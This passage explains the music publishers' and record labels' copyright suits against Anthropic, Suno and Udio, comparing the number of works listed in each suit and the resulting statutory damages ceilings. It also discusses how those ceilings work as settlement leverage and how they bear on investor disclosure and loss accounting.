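Udio and Suno sell AI systems that generate music. The major labels sued both in June 2024 over short lists of recordings, then tried to add tens of thousands more. Judges in New York and Massachusetts refused, as Judge Lee had when the publishers tried to add torrenting claims. Like the publishers, the labels then filed second suits.

| Defendant | Works in the first suit | Works in the second suit | Increase in the ceiling |
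|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 499 | 20,517 | 41 times |
| Udio | 333 | 30,117 | 90 times |
| Suno | 560 | 60,202 | 108 times |

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*, Sony built its list from Udio's training data, which it gained access to through the first suit. Sony used audio fingerprinting, which identifies recordings by their sound, to find hundreds of thousands of its tracks in the data. It listed 30,117 of them, which it called "only a small portion" of the total. Sony's list has firmer evidence behind it than the publishers' Exhibit B, because the publishers mostly infer the copying from the datasets that Anthropic allegedly used.

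The labels' second suit against Suno is larger. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) puts the number of recordings at 60,202, so the maximum statutory damages are almost three times those in the publishers' suit. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that the labels also allege Suno found an indirect way to train its newest models on unlicensed music. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it decides fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

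The publishers made their "single-largest" claim before either suit was filed. At the end of 2026, that claim would be wrong about both the damages ceiling and the number of works.

### The other music suits against Anthropic

Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, counts five music copyright suits against Anthropic. The publishers filed two, BMG and Round Hill Music filed one each, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed one together.

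BMG says in its March 2026 complaint that it owns or controls rights in nearly four million compositions. It sued over 493 of them, for a ceiling of about $74 million. BMG also says Anthropic never replied to a December 2025 letter demanding that it stop. In October Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss BMG's copyright management information claim and part of its claim over Claude's answers. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic did not challenge the training claim, and Lee will hear the motion on 24 February 2027. The ceiling would stay the same even if Anthropic won the motion.

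Round Hill sued on 17 August over 500 compositions, which would bring at most $75 million, but it said damages might "conceivably exceed $1 billion", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. Reaching $1 billion would take about 6,667 songs. Round Hill calls its list a representative sample and plans to expand it to perhaps 10,000 works or more, which would raise the maximum to at least $1.5 billion. Even if it listed all 14,364 compositions in which it has rights, the maximum would be $2.15 billion.

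Only the Sony and Warner suit, filed on 28 August, is on the same scale as the publishers' second suit. Sony and Warner ask for the same maximum rates. Exhibit A to their complaint lists "hundreds or more" torrented songs, and Exhibit B lists "tens of thousands" allegedly used in training. The body of the complaint gives no exact total.

The ceiling on infringement damages would reach $3 billion at 20,000 songs and pass the publishers' $3.08 billion at 20,518. "Tens of thousands" literally means at least 20,000, so the new suit probably matches or exceeds the older one. At 30,000 songs, the ceiling would be $4.5 billion. But people also use "tens of thousands" loosely for anything above 10,000, and at 12,000 songs the ceiling would be only $1.8 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) sensibly described the theoretical exposure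 only as "in the multi-billion-dollar range". Sony and Warner say they intend to ask for permission to add more songs.

If the Sony and Warner list has 20,000 songs, the five suits have a combined ceiling of about $6.3 billion. That sum probably counts some songs twice. "Eye of the Tiger", for example, appears in both the publishers' second complaint and the Sony and Warner complaint, presumably because different companies hold shares of it. Each owner might seek its own award because the suits are separate. BMG and Concord are now plaintiffs in separate cases, so their planned merger, which Music Business Worldwide expected to close in the last quarter of 2026, could reduce some of the conflicts over ownership.

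### Anthropic's reply that the claims are recycled

Anthropic told Fortune that the Sony and Warner suit was the third from the same lawyers, "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". This is largely accurate. The law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak represents the plaintiffs in all three cases. Sony and Warner bring the same four claims, against the same three defendants, that remained in the publishers' second suit in August. Much of their account of the torrenting comes from *Bartz*.

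Some of the material is newer, however. Sony and Warner quote Mann's formal answer in the publishers' second suit, in which he admitted that Amodei approved the LibGen download. They also sue over models that Anthropic released as late as July 2026, including Claude Opus 5. And they allege that Anthropic trained at least one commercial Claude model on text generated by a different model, which had been trained on pirated books. Proving this would weaken Anthropic's statement that it did not train its commercial models on the torrented books.

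The repetition has little effect on the damages. Sony and Warner are suing over their own rights, and Anthropic would not owe them less because Universal and Concord sued first. The repetition matters more to how the courts handle the cases. If Anthropic used every publisher's lyrics in much the same way, a single ruling on fair use could decide most of the damages at stake in all five suits.

### What a ceiling is useful for

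High potential damages give the copyright owner bargaining power. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026), the labels tried to add 60,000 recordings in the hope that a possible $9 billion bill would push Suno to settle and take licenses. Threatening a defendant with a long list of recordings also takes fairly little effort. In May, when the labels were still trying to expand their lists against Suno and Udio, Complete Music Update (2026) noted that the parties could postpone checking who owns each recording until after a fair use ruling, and might never have to do it if the defendant settled first.

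How well this works depends on the defendant. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025, so a $9 billion award would have been more than three times the company's value. The publishers' ceiling of $3.08 billion is about 0.3% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so an award that size would hurt the company but not threaten its existence. Still, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of that award is an expected loss of about $31 million, which gives Anthropic a reason to settle if the amount is low enough.

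The labels also reached agreements without listing so many recordings. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, when the suit covered 560 recordings and statutory damages could reach at most $84 million. Universal and Warner had both made deals with Udio before Sony filed its suit over 30,117 recordings. AI music companies need licenses for their future products, which may have influenced them more than the theoretical damages. Anthropic has less need to license lyrics, so the publishers may have to rely more on the threat of damages.

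Large claims can also affect what a company tells investors. By Faisal's account, Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. US securities rules require public companies to describe important pending lawsuits and what the plaintiffs are seeking. A company can generally leave out a claim for damages worth less than 10% of its current assets, but it has to add together suits that raise largely the same issues. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. If it still had most of that money, the threshold would be around $6 billion. The publishers' second suit might then fall below the threshold, while the five music suits together might come close to it. Many companies describe such cases anyway, to avoid being accused later of hiding a risk.

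Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit when the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. A damages ceiling meets neither condition, because it assumes that the copyright owner wins on every work and doesn't measure how likely that is. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company discloses it without recording it, and either gives an estimate or range or explains that it cannot make one.

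A ceiling depends heavily on how many works the owner chooses to list. BMG listed 493 songs out of nearly four million, so the gap between its ceiling of about $74 million and the publishers' $3.08 billion doesn't show that Anthropic copied 42 times as many of the publishers' songs. If Sony had listed 200,000 of the recordings it says it found in Udio's data, its ceiling would have been $30 billion instead of $4.5 billion for the same conduct by Udio.
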